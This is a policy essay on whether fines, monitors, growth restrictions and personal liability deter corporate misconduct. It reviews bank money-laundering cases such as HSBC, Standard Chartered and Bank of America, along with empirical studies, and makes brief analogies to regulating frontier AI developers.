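Glencore had two monitors, so the total is five monitorships at four companies, or four at three companies excluding Stericycle. The Fraud Section lists only six appointments since the start of 2022, including these five. The review left in place the sixth, at the military housing company Balfour Beatty Communities, as well as TD Bank's, according to *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty* (Lynch and Prentice, 2025).

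The early endings give little evidence of whether the monitors had succeeded. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025), prosecutors told the court that they were using their "sole discretion" to end one of Glencore's monitorships. They published no findings about the company's controls. Glencore said it had made significant progress.

Binance was negotiating for early release from monitoring in September 2025. A year later it still had a monitor from its 2023 guilty plea, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026). *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions* (McKay, 2026) reported that by then the department was investigating whether Binance had violated sanctions on Iran. Binance says it has zero tolerance for sanctions violations. Even if investigators prove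 a breach, outsiders will not know whether the monitor missed it or helped to uncover it unless someone publishes the monitor's reports.

### Stopping growth or reaching individuals

Some critics prefer sanctions that a company cannot settle with money. The best-known American example is the Federal Reserve's 2018 cap on the total assets of the bank Wells Fargo. A growth restriction costs a company money every month until the regulator is satisfied. Suppose proper repairs would cost $400 million. A company that has already paid its fine still saves that amount by putting them off for as long as nobody checks. But if a restriction costs it $50 million a month in lost business, the repairs pay for themselves in eight months.

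The regulator only has to judge when the repairs are good enough, not estimate the company's gain or the chance of detection. Because the restriction limits future growth rather than taking existing cash, it also avoids part of the deterrence trap. It also personally affects managers whose bonuses and share awards depend on growth.

Personal liability affects managers more directly. In Coffee's example, a middle manager broke the law because missing a profit target meant a 50% chance of dismissal. A real prospect of prosecution or a ban from the industry would change that calculation in a way that a corporate fine does not. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, wrote in 2014 that successfully prosecuting individuals deters far more than internal compliance measures, which he called "often little more than window-dressing". Galeotti, whose views on corporate enforcement are very different,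 also gave priority to prosecuting individuals in his 2025 policy.

Recovering managers' pay is a milder form of personal liability, and it works best while the company still holds the money. After the scandal over Wells Fargo's unauthorised customer accounts, two senior executives gave up $60 million in shares they had not yet fully earned. Jennings recounts that the board moved to recover another $75 million only after the two had left.

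Restrictions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A bank that cannot grow may turn away borrowers, and a ban on new AI models would affect the businesses that build on them and might send customers to a less careful rival. Such fears have long made authorities cautious. Oklahoma officials settled with the telecoms company MCI partly because they thought an indictment could bankrupt it, eliminating jobs and damaging state pension funds. Regulators therefore rarely restrict growth, and a sanction that companies do not expect to face deters few of them, even if it is severe. Cases against individuals are difficult for a different reason. Knowledge in a large organisation is spread across many people, so prosecutors may be unable to prove that any one of them knew enough.

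### Paying only for reform that works

Jennings proposes a change that could be combined with any of these sanctions. A company that promises reforms now gets a lower penalty on the day it settles. If the reforms fail, the authority has to discover the failure and then withdraw the leniency, which requires internal approval and must respect due process and contract law. Authorities rarely revive the prosecution because doing so is so drastic. Jennings cites research by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that of 38 companies that faced another criminal case after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, only seven suffered any consequence for breaching the earlier deal.

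Under what Jennings calls follow-up enforcement, the company and the authority would agree at settlement on measurable goals, a full penalty and the largest discount the company could earn. Management would choose its own methods. At a fixed later date, the authority would check the results, actively looking for small violations as well as large ones, and then grant all, some or none of the discount. For example, a company that had bribed customs officers might face a $100 million penalty with a possible discount of $40 million. To earn the discount, it would have to show that the bribes had stopped, and running anti-bribery training would no longer be enough. Jennings expects this to work better because withholding a benefit is easier than taking one back, and because the checks would gradually show which reforms work.

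The authority would have to do the checking. Jennings says that authorities neglect old cases, but argues that they could not avoid checking if the discount depended on the result. A goal of zero violations also rewards a company for not finding any, so the authority cannot rely on the company's own figures.

Rare disasters are harder to handle. An AI developer with a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year would have about a 97% chance of going three years without one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. The goals would have to concern things that happen often, such as whether staff finish the required tests before each release, or how easily outside testers get past a model's safeguards.

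### The questions in dispute

The competing views make different predictions about how companies behave, and past cases can test at least some of them.

- **Do companies reoffend?** If large fines deter, a company that has paid one should seldom commit the same kind of violation again. Public Citizen found that 15% of the Justice Department's agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders, but it counted later criminal cases generally. Jennings would count only a violation that shares a cause with the earlier one.
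- **Do companies absorb fines as a cost?** Critics expect a penalty to leave profits, executive pay and business plans much as they were. Defenders of fines expect companies to spend more on controls, including companies that have only watched a rival pay.
- **Does a monitor's effect last?** Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, interviewed monitors and regulators and concluded that monitorships were much less ambitious than official statements implied. The device maker Biomet had a monitor from 2012, and the company formed by its merger with Zimmer had to take another in 2017.
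- **Do growth restrictions and personal liability do better?** Authorities tend to save them for the worst cases, so a simple comparison with companies that were only fined could mislead in either direction.
- **Does any of this apply to AI developers?** Banks have detailed rules, permanent examiners and decades of past cases. A frontier developer largely writes its own safety rules, may change its product every few months, and could cause harm that no later penalty would repair.

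## Do banks break money-laundering rules again after large settlements?

Several of the world's largest banks have settled a money-laundering case and later paid another penalty. Whether these cases prove that fines do not work, as critics often claim, depends on when the misconduct happened and how large the first penalty was. Authorities usually punish conduct years after it happened, so a bank can pay a second penalty for something it did before the first. Some first penalties were also too small to test whether large fines deter misconduct, and in one well-known recent case the first order carried no fine.

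| Bank | Earlier settlement | Later penalty | When the later conduct took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | About $1.9 billion, 2012 | £63.9 million in the UK, 2021 | March 2010 to March 2018 |
| Standard Chartered | About $670 million, 2012 | $300 million, 2014 | Mostly after the 2012 settlement |
| Standard Chartered | The same | About $1.1 billion, 2019 | Mostly 2007 to 2011, some until 2014 |
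| Deutsche Bank | $58 million, 2015, and $41 million, 2017 | $186 million, 2023 | After both orders, plus older conduct from 2007 to 2015 |
| UBS Financial Services | $14.5 million, 2018 | $125 million, 2026 | After the 2018 order, until 2023 |
| Bank of America | Order without a fine, 2024 | $1.2 billion, 2026 | January 2018 to July 2025 |

### HSBC and Standard Chartered: large penalties and monitors

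The U.S. Treasury Department described HSBC's settlement of December 2012 as the largest bank settlement in American history. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, the bank forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. Its American subsidiary badly understaffed its compliance department from 2006 to 2010, and until 2009 it put Mexico in its lowest risk category. The subsidiary failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary. The wider group also processed about $660 million in prohibited payments for customers in Iran and other countries under US sanctions, partly by deleting details that would have identified those customers.

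HSBC promised better controls across its global business in return for a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. It replaced almost all its senior managers, took back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers and agreed to delay part of its top executives' bonuses while the agreement lasted. Breuer, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, announced that a monitor would oversee the bank for all five years. Few settlements have combined so many of the measures that reformers ask for, although prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

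Nine years later, in December 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC's main UK bank £63.9 million (about $85 million) for serious weaknesses in the software it used to flag suspicious transactions. The weaknesses lasted from 31 March 2010 to 31 March 2018. Until 2014 the bank had not considered whether the patterns its software looked for covered the relevant risks. It also had not properly tested the settings that decided whether a transaction looked suspicious, or checked that the data going into the system were accurate and complete. The FCA found that the bank had been slow to fix the problem even though it had come up many times.

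The entire American agreement falls within those eight years, and the British weaknesses continued for more than three months after US prosecutors dropped their charges in December 2017. The FCA said its case concerned UK law and was not part of the 2012 American action. The fine shows that a $1.9 billion settlement, new management and a monitor did not bring one of the group's largest businesses up to standard within five years. It is not evidence that HSBC started breaking the rules again after it settled, because the failures began in 2010, before the settlement. HSBC carried out a large repair programme under the FCA's supervision, and its controls could well have been worse without the American settlement.

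HSBC signed two more agreements with US prosecutors, in 2018 over currency-market fraud committed in 2010 and 2011, and in 2019 over helping American clients evade taxes between 2000 and 2010. The law professors Lund and Sarin, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), cite this sequence as a case in which agreements and penalties did not appear to deter later misdeeds. However, the conduct in both cases ended before HSBC signed the 2012 agreement, so it is not evidence of whether that agreement deterred misconduct.

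Standard Chartered, another London-based bank, is stronger evidence against large settlements. In 2012 it agreed to pay US state and federal authorities about $670 million over concealed transactions with Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. Roughly half went to New York's Department of Financial Services, which also made the bank accept a monitor.

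Two years later the New York regulator fined the bank another $300 million. The regulator had learned from the monitor that the transaction-monitoring system the bank had promised to repair was still failing to flag large numbers of risky payments. The earlier large penalty and the monitor had not made the bank finish the repairs, but without the monitor the authorities might not have found out for years.

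In April 2019 Standard Chartered paid about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities, by far its largest penalty. Most of the American case concerned employees in Dubai who had helped customers connected with Iran between 2007 and 2011, before the first settlement. But some prohibited payments continued until 2014, so a small part of the conduct was repeat offending of the same kind. Prosecutors extended the bank's existing agreement instead of taking the bank to trial. By 2019 they had granted five such extensions, according to a table in Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*.

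### Deutsche Bank and UBS: repairs left unfinished

In 2015, the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $58 million over sanctions, and the bank accepted an order to set up a new worldwide compliance programme with yearly reviews by an outside firm. In 2017, the Federal Reserve fined it $41 million over money-laundering controls, and the bank accepted an order to fix its monitoring of transactions in the United States.

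In July 2023, eight years after the first order, the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $186 million for making too little progress on both orders (Rusch, *Federal Reserve Imposes $186 Million in Civil Money Penalties Against Deutsche Bank*). It criticised the bank's customer checks, data, monitoring and reporting, and its handling of the outside reviews meant to verify its work. The bank was judged against its own promises, so the later violation clearly took place after the earlier penalty.

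The $186 million fine also covered payments that Deutsche Bank processed between 2007 and 2015 for the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. These totalled more than $267 billion, and many were for high-risk customers from outside Estonia. Deutsche Bank's own compliance staff raised serious concerns in 2013 and 2014. The relationship ended before the Federal Reserve issued its 2017 order, so only part of the fine was for repeat offending.

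The brokerage UBS Financial Services is the clearest case of a firm continuing the same violation after a penalty. In 2018 it settled over failures from 2004 to 2017, including poor monitoring of foreign-currency wire transfers, and agreed to improve that monitoring. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026), the firm made no changes until 2021, and its new system did not work properly until 2023, after it had brought in a consultant.

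In the meantime, staff relied on a manual process that included a spreadsheet with faulty code, and at times they did not monitor foreign-currency transactions at all. Over four years, the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wire transfers worth over $10.5 billion. Its leaders knew about the delay but did not tell FinCEN, which discovered it only when following up on a regulatory examination.

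FinCEN counted $48 million that the firm owed other bodies for the same conduct towards its $125 million penalty. It will also waive up to $15 million to cover the cost of consultants, who must look for unreported suspicious transactions and test the firm's current programme. The Treasury could therefore receive as little as $62 million. The waiver resembles the follow-up enforcement that Jennings proposed, except that the firm earns it by paying for the consultants' work, whatever they find.

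Both banks broke the rules mainly by not doing work they had already agreed to do. This is easier to explain than a new crime, because delaying expensive work saves money. But neither case provides much evidence about the effect of large fines. The $41 million that Deutsche Bank paid in 2017 was well under 1% of its revenue that year, and $14.5 million was a small sum for a brokerage owned by one of the world's largest wealth managers. Under the deterrence condition, a bank that expected penalties of this size would have little financial reason to do the work quickly.

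### Bank of America: an order without a fine

Bank of America had received no earlier fine for the failures that led to its October 2026 penalty, so the case is not an example of a bank reoffending after a large fine. On 23 December 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued an order over the bank's money-laundering and sanctions controls. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) reported that the order carried no monetary penalty and that the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

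The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) found that the bank had set poor thresholds for deciding when an alert should lead to an investigation, put too few resources into investigations and failed to file required reports of suspicious activity. The bank had also made too little progress on fixing a weakness in its customer checks that the OCC had already reported to it. The order gave the bank 30 days to appoint a compliance committee with a majority of outside directors, 60 days to propose an independent consultant and 90 days to submit a repair plan. Other consultants would test the monitoring software and look for suspicious transactions that the bank had missed.

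On 13 October 2026, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion. News reports also mentioned a $750 million fine by the OCC, the largest in that agency's history, but FinCEN counted that amount towards its own penalty, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. A separate sanctions settlement of $11.6 million brought the total to just over $1.21 billion.

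Bank of America failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). More than $1 billion of that involved government priorities such as Chinese money-laundering networks. The bank also admitted that it had "willfully" violated the law. In civil money-laundering cases, the government needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness to prove willfulness, according to a footnote in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The admission therefore does not mean that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

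FinCEN dated the conduct from at least 1 January 2018 to 1 July 2025. Only the last six months came after the OCC's order, which is too short a time to judge whether the order worked. The bank had 90 days just to write a plan, so it could not have rebuilt its monitoring by July 2025. The 2026 penalty therefore mostly punished conduct from before either agency had taken public action.

The case does suggest that private criticism from examiners, a weaker tool than a fine, was not enough. OCC examiners had told the bank about the problem with its customer checks before 2024, and it had not made acceptable progress. Because such cases take so long, it will not be clear until the 2030s whether a $1.2 billion fine works better.

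The case also shows that whether a bank is a repeat offender can depend on the definition. In July 2023 Bank of America had faced $250 million in enforcement actions over its consumer business, including for illegal fees and accounts opened without customers' permission. The bank would be a repeat offender if any later violation counted, but not if only money-laundering violations that follow a money-laundering fine did.

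### How many companies reoffend

These banks are poor evidence of how common repeat offending is, because most of them became well known by getting into trouble again, while a bank that settled once and then ran a good programme attracts little attention. Researchers have tried to measure repeat offending across whole groups of companies, but none of the main counts separates money laundering from other offences.

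Lund and Sarin started with 384 federal criminal cases against publicly traded companies between 2001 and 2018, including cases that ended in settlements. They matched companies to their parents and merged cases about the same misconduct, which left 348 cases against 272 companies. Of these companies, 51 (19%) faced more than one case, and together they accounted for 127 of the 348 cases, or more than a third.

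The share of cases involving repeat offenders rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and peaked at 50% in 2015. Some increase was inevitable, since a company in a 2015 case had 14 earlier years in which it could have offended, while a company in a 2002 case had only one. Lund and Sarin argue that this cannot explain such a sudden jump. Another possible explanation is that prosecutors spent those years working through misconduct from around the time of the financial crisis, much of it at the same few banks. UBS, for example, settled criminal cases in 2009, 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2015. Such a cluster could come from overlapping violations, committed before the bank had a chance to learn from its first penalty.

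In the same study, repeat offenders paid larger fines in dollars, an average of $256 million against $122 million for companies with one case. But their fines equalled 0.22% of their assets and 0.55% of their revenue, against 16.84% and 19.28% for one-time offenders. Repeat offenders also paid less, relative to their size, for later offences than for their first.

Lund and Sarin suggest that prosecutors may have an unofficial ceiling on fines in mind, or that companies get better at negotiating with practice. They also accept that smaller companies may have committed worse crimes for their size. They calculate that a fine of 16% of assets would have been $81 billion for Volkswagen. Average percentages can also mislead, because a few tiny companies fined more than their assets would raise the average.

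Large companies may reoffend because their fines are relatively small, but the data would look much the same if fines had no effect, since large companies would still offend more often and pay a smaller share of their assets. Bank of America had about $2.7 trillion in assets in 2026, so its $1.2 billion penalty equalled 0.04% of them, far below even the average for repeat offenders.

Public Citizen counted 38 repeat offenders, half of them banks or other financial firms. They had signed 78 of the 535 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department had made since 1992, which is the source of the group's 15% figure. But the 78 include each company's first agreement, and only 40, or about 7% of the total, were later ones. If each of the remaining 457 agreements was with a different company, then 38 of roughly 495 companies, or 8%, had another criminal case.

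Public Citizen's figure is less than half of Lund and Sarin's 19%. Its total includes many companies that were small or had little time to reoffend. About 80 of the agreements, nearly all from 2015, were with Swiss banks that had come forward under a tax amnesty programme. Lund and Sarin looked only at publicly traded companies, which tend to be larger.

Of Public Citizen's 38 companies, 12 faced a new criminal case before their earlier agreement expired, and another nine did within 18 months afterwards. The group treats all 21 as apparent breaches that prosecutors ignored. Some probably were, but HSBC's currency case, which came a month after its 2012 agreement ended, concerned conduct from before the agreement began. A promise not to commit further crimes does not cover earlier, undiscovered ones. Across all 535 agreements, the department acted on seven breaches, which led to three prosecutions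 and four extensions.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, when she changed the Justice Department's policy on monitors in October 2021, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. She attributed the figure to a recent review of data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which represents business, objected that the policies announced in the same speech did not appear to be supported by data.

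The department's figure is a share of settlements, but the public usually wants to know what share of companies settle again. Suppose the department reaches 100 settlements in a year, and 15 involve companies that had settled before. If 300 companies had settled before that year, 5% of them settled again. If 1,500 had, only 1% did. The department's figure would be 15% in both cases.

The definition of a repeat offender was also widening. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s “Déjà vu All Over Again” for Corporate Crime* (2021) explains that the 2021 policy let prosecutors count unrelated earlier misconduct if it pointed to an ineffective compliance programme. A broad enough definition makes every large company a repeat offender. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 50 top Fortune 500 corporations that counted penalties of all kinds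 from many agencies. The companies averaged 12 violations a year, and all 50 reoffended within five years, so this measure cannot show which penalties work.

### Why these numbers are hard to read

Company size alone can produce a large difference in repeat offending. Suppose a company has a 0.1% chance each year of a detected violation for every 1,000 employees. Over ten years, a firm with 2,000 employees would have about a 2% chance of at least one detected violation, and a bank with 200,000 employees would have about an 86% chance, even though the rate per employee is the same.

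Lund and Sarin point out that large banks also face much closer scrutiny from examiners, and that prosecutors gain more attention from a case against a famous company. A settlement increases the scrutiny, because the bank then has to accept consultants or a monitor, who look for the kind of violation that caused the first case. Standard Chartered's 2014 fine came about this way. A bank with equally poor software but no monitor might have seemed to have a clean record. Lund and Sarin tested for this by comparing settlement terms, and found that repeat offenders were no more likely than other companies to have had a monitor or a required audit after their first case. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison does not account for scrutiny from examiners, which varies from bank to bank.

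Counting recent settlements makes repeat offending seem rarer than it is, because penalties for later violations come years after the violations begin. In the cases here, the delay was usually between six and eleven years. UBS Financial Services would have counted as a success for more than seven years after its 2018 settlement, while its leaders knew that the promised repairs were late. A bank that settled in 2022 and stopped its repairs the next day would probably still look reformed in 2026.

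Reoffending seems more common than it is when old conduct comes to light after a settlement. HSBC's currency and tax cases, most of Standard Chartered's 2019 penalty and the Danske part of Deutsche Bank's fine all concerned conduct from before the bank's earlier settlement, so they don't show that the settlement failed. Researchers could correct for this by sorting cases by the date of the conduct. Settlement documents usually state that date, but the public databases mostly record when the company paid.

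The hardest problem is that nobody sees the violations that a fine prevented. Suppose ten banks pay large fines and four of them later commit the same kind of violation. The fines prevented three violations if seven banks would have done so without them, but none if only four would have, and we would observe four violations in both cases.

The US government measures burglary directly but not corporate misconduct, so Lund and Sarin used three substitutes: reports in which banks named their own insiders as suspects, consumer complaints about financial firms, and whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission. All three rose during the 2010s, while fines were rising for most of the decade. Lund and Sarin took this as a sign that large fines were not holding misconduct down. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because banks were under pressure to report more, the complaints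 system was new, and whistleblowers could earn large rewards.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing banks that paid large fines with banks that did not would be misleading, because authorities fine the banks with the worst controls. Fined banks might do worse than the others afterwards even if every fine had helped. They might also improve for reasons unrelated to the fine, since a bank at its lowest point has more room to get better.

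A useful comparison would be among banks of similar size, type of business and intensity of supervision, where examiners had found similar weaknesses at about the same time. Some would have paid a large fine along with an order, and others would have received only an order, as Bank of America did in 2024. The reason some were fined and others were not would have to be unrelated to how bad their controls were. It might be a change of leadership at an agency, or a legal time limit that ran out on some cases but not others.

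The researchers would then need a measure of safety that did not depend on whether authorities had brought another case. One possibility is the lookback, in which outside reviewers re-examine past transactions and identify suspicious ones that the bank failed to report. Suppose reviewers found that the fined banks missed 30% of suspicious transactions before the penalty and 12% three years later, while the banks that received only an order went from 30% to 20%. The estimated effect of the fine would be the extra eight percentage points of improvement at the fined banks. The reviewers would have to use the same method at every bank, which they do not do at present.

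Regulators already have some of the necessary information, because examiners record the weaknesses they find and whether the bank has corrected them. Regulators keep those records confidential, so outside researchers cannot make the comparison. There are also only a few dozen very large banks in the world, so a study of them could miss a moderate effect.

Even this design would miss the effect on companies that were never fined, which matters most in Becker's theory. If a $1.2 billion penalty for Bank of America also led its rivals to repair their software, comparing them with Bank of America would make the fine look useless. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare how controls changed over the same years at these banks and at banks with less reason to fear the same regulator, such as those in another country.

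## Do companies absorb fines as a cost?

If companies treat fines as a cost of breaking the law, the fines should be small compared with what they gain, and they should carry on as before. Researchers have tested this by tracking profits, share prices and recorded violations after a penalty. Profit is an imperfect guide to conduct, because a company can lose money on a fine without changing its behaviour, and a fine too small for shareholders to notice can still convince managers that the regulator is serious.

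### Fines and bank profits

Banks appear to lose money when authorities fine them for cheating customers or rigging markets, but not when the fine is for weak money-laundering controls. Ferwerda and Zwiers (2022), in *Do Banks Profit from Failing to Control Money Laundering?*, collected 713 penalties totalling $227 billion that 36 international banks paid between 2006 and 2019. They compared each bank's results in years when its total penalties were larger with its results in other years, adjusting for the bank's size, capital and costs, and for economic growth and interest rates.

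Overall, an extra $1.57 billion in fines at a bank of average size was associated with about $1.08 billion less profit before tax and $690 million less after tax. This association came from US banks. Ferwerda and Zwiers found none at European banks, whose fines were about a third as large on average. Deposits grew more slowly in years when a bank paid a fine, but the size of the fine made no clear difference.

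The results varied with the reason for the fine:

| Reason for the fine | Whose misconduct | Average per bank per year | After-tax return on assets | Deposit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to investors or consumers | The bank's | $317 million | Lower | No clear change |
| Manipulating interest or exchange rates | The bank's | $45 million | Lower | Lower |
| Faulty data sent to authorities | The bank's | $2 million | Lower | Lower |
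| Breaking sanctions | Customers' | $46 million | No clear change | No clear change |
| Weak money-laundering controls | Customers' | $26 million | Higher | Higher |
| Tax violations | Customers' | $16 million | No clear change | No clear change |

Each dollar that banks were fined over money laundering was associated with about 34 cents more after-tax profit in the same year. Ferwerda and Zwiers suggest several explanations, none of which they could test. The fines may be smaller than what banks earn from the customers they should have turned away. Investors may see a fine as a sign that the bank puts profit first, and money launderers may see it as a sign that the bank is a good place to take their money.

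The gain after money-laundering fines could be a coincidence, as the loss after fines for faulty data probably was. In the same set of results, each dollar of faulty-data fines went with about $21 less pre-tax profit. Such small fines are unlikely to have reduced profit that much within a year, so the banks that paid them were probably having a bad year anyway. Accounting may also play a part, because a bank that expects a fine sets money aside in advance. The cost then reduces profit in an earlier year, and if the bank has set aside too much, the surplus returns to profit when it settles.

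Ferwerda and Zwiers tried to test whether fines reduce bank profits or low profits lead to fines, since less profitable banks may cut more corners. They used the usual remedy, an instrumental variable, which is something that affects fines but has no other connection with profits. They chose elections, reasoning that governments want to look tough on banks when they need votes. But elections predicted the size of fines only weakly, scoring 4.3 or less on a test where researchers usually want at least 10. Elections can also affect bank profits in other ways, such as through economic policy. With this method, the estimated loss of profit was larger but no longer statistically significant. Ferwerda and Zwiers applied the method only to all fines together, so it does not support their finding about money laundering.

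Tax deductions can also reduce the cost of a fine. Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial penalties and bank performance*, studied 671 penalties on 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Larger penalties were associated with lower pre-tax profits but not with lower after-tax profits, because banks could deduct some penalties from their taxable income. At a tax rate of 25%, a deductible penalty of $100 million costs shareholders only $75 million. A deductible penalty would therefore have to be a third larger to have the same effect as a non-deductible one.

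Neither study measures how banks behaved after they were fined. If a bank responded to a fine by hiring 2,000 compliance staff, its profits would fall in later years, but Ferwerda and Zwiers compare fines with profits in the same year. A bank that ignored its fine would look better on this measure than one that reformed. All 36 banks also paid at least one fine during the period, so the study has no comparison group of banks that were never fined. The results are consistent with the view that money-laundering fines have been too small to hurt banks, but they do not establish that banks profited overall from breaking the rules.

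### Reputational penalties

A fined company can also lose customers, investors and staff. Economists call this loss the reputational penalty and usually estimate it from share prices. They measure how far the shares fall when the news comes out, allow for movements in the whole market, and subtract the fine and any compensation. If a company worth $10 billion loses 3% of its value, or $300 million, on news of a $30 million fine, the reputational penalty is $270 million.

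Companies that commit accounting fraud lose much more from damage to their reputation than from legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the total legal penalties.

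Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the share prices of companies that broke environmental laws fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, so the companies lost little beyond what the authorities made them pay. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. With more recent cases, they found a smaller fall in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty.

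In the cases these American studies cover, news usually comes out in stages over several years. Investors may hear rumours first, then news of an investigation, a settlement and finally private lawsuits, so it is difficult to tell how much each announcement contributed to a fall in the share price. Britain offered a clearer test because, until about 2011, its financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, announced a case only after finishing it and setting the fine, and private lawsuits by investors were very rare. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, collected all 341 cases that the authority and the London Stock Exchange announced between January 2001 and January 2011, and measured how investors reacted in those involving publicly traded companies.

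In 2009 The Times dismissed the authority's fines as "a footling expense". Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine on average, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Share prices did not react when it had hurt outsiders, among whom they count people harmed by money laundering. The loss did not depend on the size of the fine, and it was smaller for larger companies. They also tested and ruled out the possibility that shares fell simply because the company had to give up a profitable illegal activity.

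Harming customers or investors costs a company money because they can change how they deal with it. A customer who learns that a bank sold bad investments can leave or demand better terms, and an investor who has read false accounts will want a higher return before trusting the company again. But the victims of a drug gang that launders its profits through the bank have no business to withdraw, and the bank's customers get the same service as before. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger when the harm falls on outsiders, because the market adds no penalty of its own.

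The same reasoning applies to frontier AI developers. If a developer leaks its users' data, those users have a reason to leave, but if a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital, most of its customers are no worse off. Some businesses and governments might still leave for fear of being attacked next, and a developer that depends on public trust may lose more than a bank would. But customers will probably punish a developer less for the harms that worry regulators most than for harm to themselves.

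### Discounts in bribery settlements

Companies often negotiate their fines down, sometimes to less than they gained from the misconduct. Haugh and McCartney's *DPA Discounts* examined settlements under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. It found 75 deferred and non-prosecution agreements since 2011, 55 of which gave enough detail to analyse.

Prosecutors calculate these fines under federal sentencing guidelines. They start with a base fine, which in a large bribery case usually equals the company's gain, and multiply it by a lower and an upper multiplier to get a range. The multipliers depend on the company's culpability score, which rises if, for example, senior staff took part and falls if the company cooperated. The telecoms company VimpelCom, which paid bribes to win business in Uzbekistan, had a base fine of $523 million and a score of 8,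 which gave multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2 and a range of $837 million to $1.67 billion. Its criminal penalty was $460 million, 45% below the bottom of the range and less than it had gained.

VimpelCom's discount was unusually large, but discounts were common. In 44 of the 55 agreements (80%), the penalty was below the bottom of the range, and no company paid more than the top of it. The average discount was 24%. Sixteen companies paid less than their base fine.

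Haugh and McCartney concluded that prosecutors habitually took about 25% off, however badly the company had behaved. In their calculation, the base fine alone explained 97% of the variation in penalties, and the culpability score added nothing. But the calculation could easily have missed a real effect of the score, because it added the score as a separate amount, whereas the guidelines multiply the base fine by a number that depends on the score. The finding that most companies paid less than the guideline range does not depend on this calculation.

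Discounts can encourage companies to report themselves, but the 25% discount was the most that Justice Department policy offered to companies that cooperated without doing so. In January 2023 the department raised that limit to 50% and offered up to 75% to companies that did report themselves.

A company sometimes pays more than the criminal penalty. VimpelCom also had to give up profits, and its settlements with American and Dutch authorities totalled about $795 million, or 1.5 times its gain. Under the deterrence condition, that payment would have deterred a similar company only if it expected at least a 66% chance of being caught. A fine at the top of the guideline range would have been enough at a 31% chance, close to the one in three that Jennings cites for corporate fraud.

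### Where penalties changed behaviour

The evidence so far suggests that many fines are too small, but none of it directly measures conduct. Regulators of pollution and workplace safety keep better records, and researchers in those fields have found that even modest penalties can work well.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1990 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges into rivers every month, so the data included violations that went unpunished. Regulators issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a regulator fined any mill in a state, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across the state. In the second year it was still about 27% lower. Only about 1.2% of monthly readings broke a limit, so a 64% fall would bring that to about 0.4%.

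Mills that had only seen a neighbour fined improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill does not know how strict its regulator is until it sees a fine. On this account, the mills learned that their regulator was prepared to punish, whereas the Haifa parents may have learned how little being late would cost them. Whether the regulator issued a fine seems to have mattered more than its size, since a 10% larger fine went with a violation rate only about 1% lower. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal orders and notices without a fine. This finding is relevant to cases like Bank of America's, in which the OCC first issued an order with no penalty.

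Twenty-four fines is a small sample, and a regulator that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in other ways. Regulators may also act after an unusually bad spell that would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward controlled for differences between states and for trends over time. They found no sign of cheating when they checked whether mills reported more pollution with an inspector present.

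Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began sending a press release to local media and trade publications whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*. *Regulation by Shaming*, by the economist Matthew Johnson (2020), uses this threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was the subject of a press release, so later differences between the employers near each workplace are probably due to the publicity.

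After a press release, other facilities improved their compliance by 73% and had fewer injuries, according to JLC's *Study*, a trade magazine's summary of the research. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same effect. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. That fits the research on share prices, because workers deal with the company directly and can quit or ask for more money.

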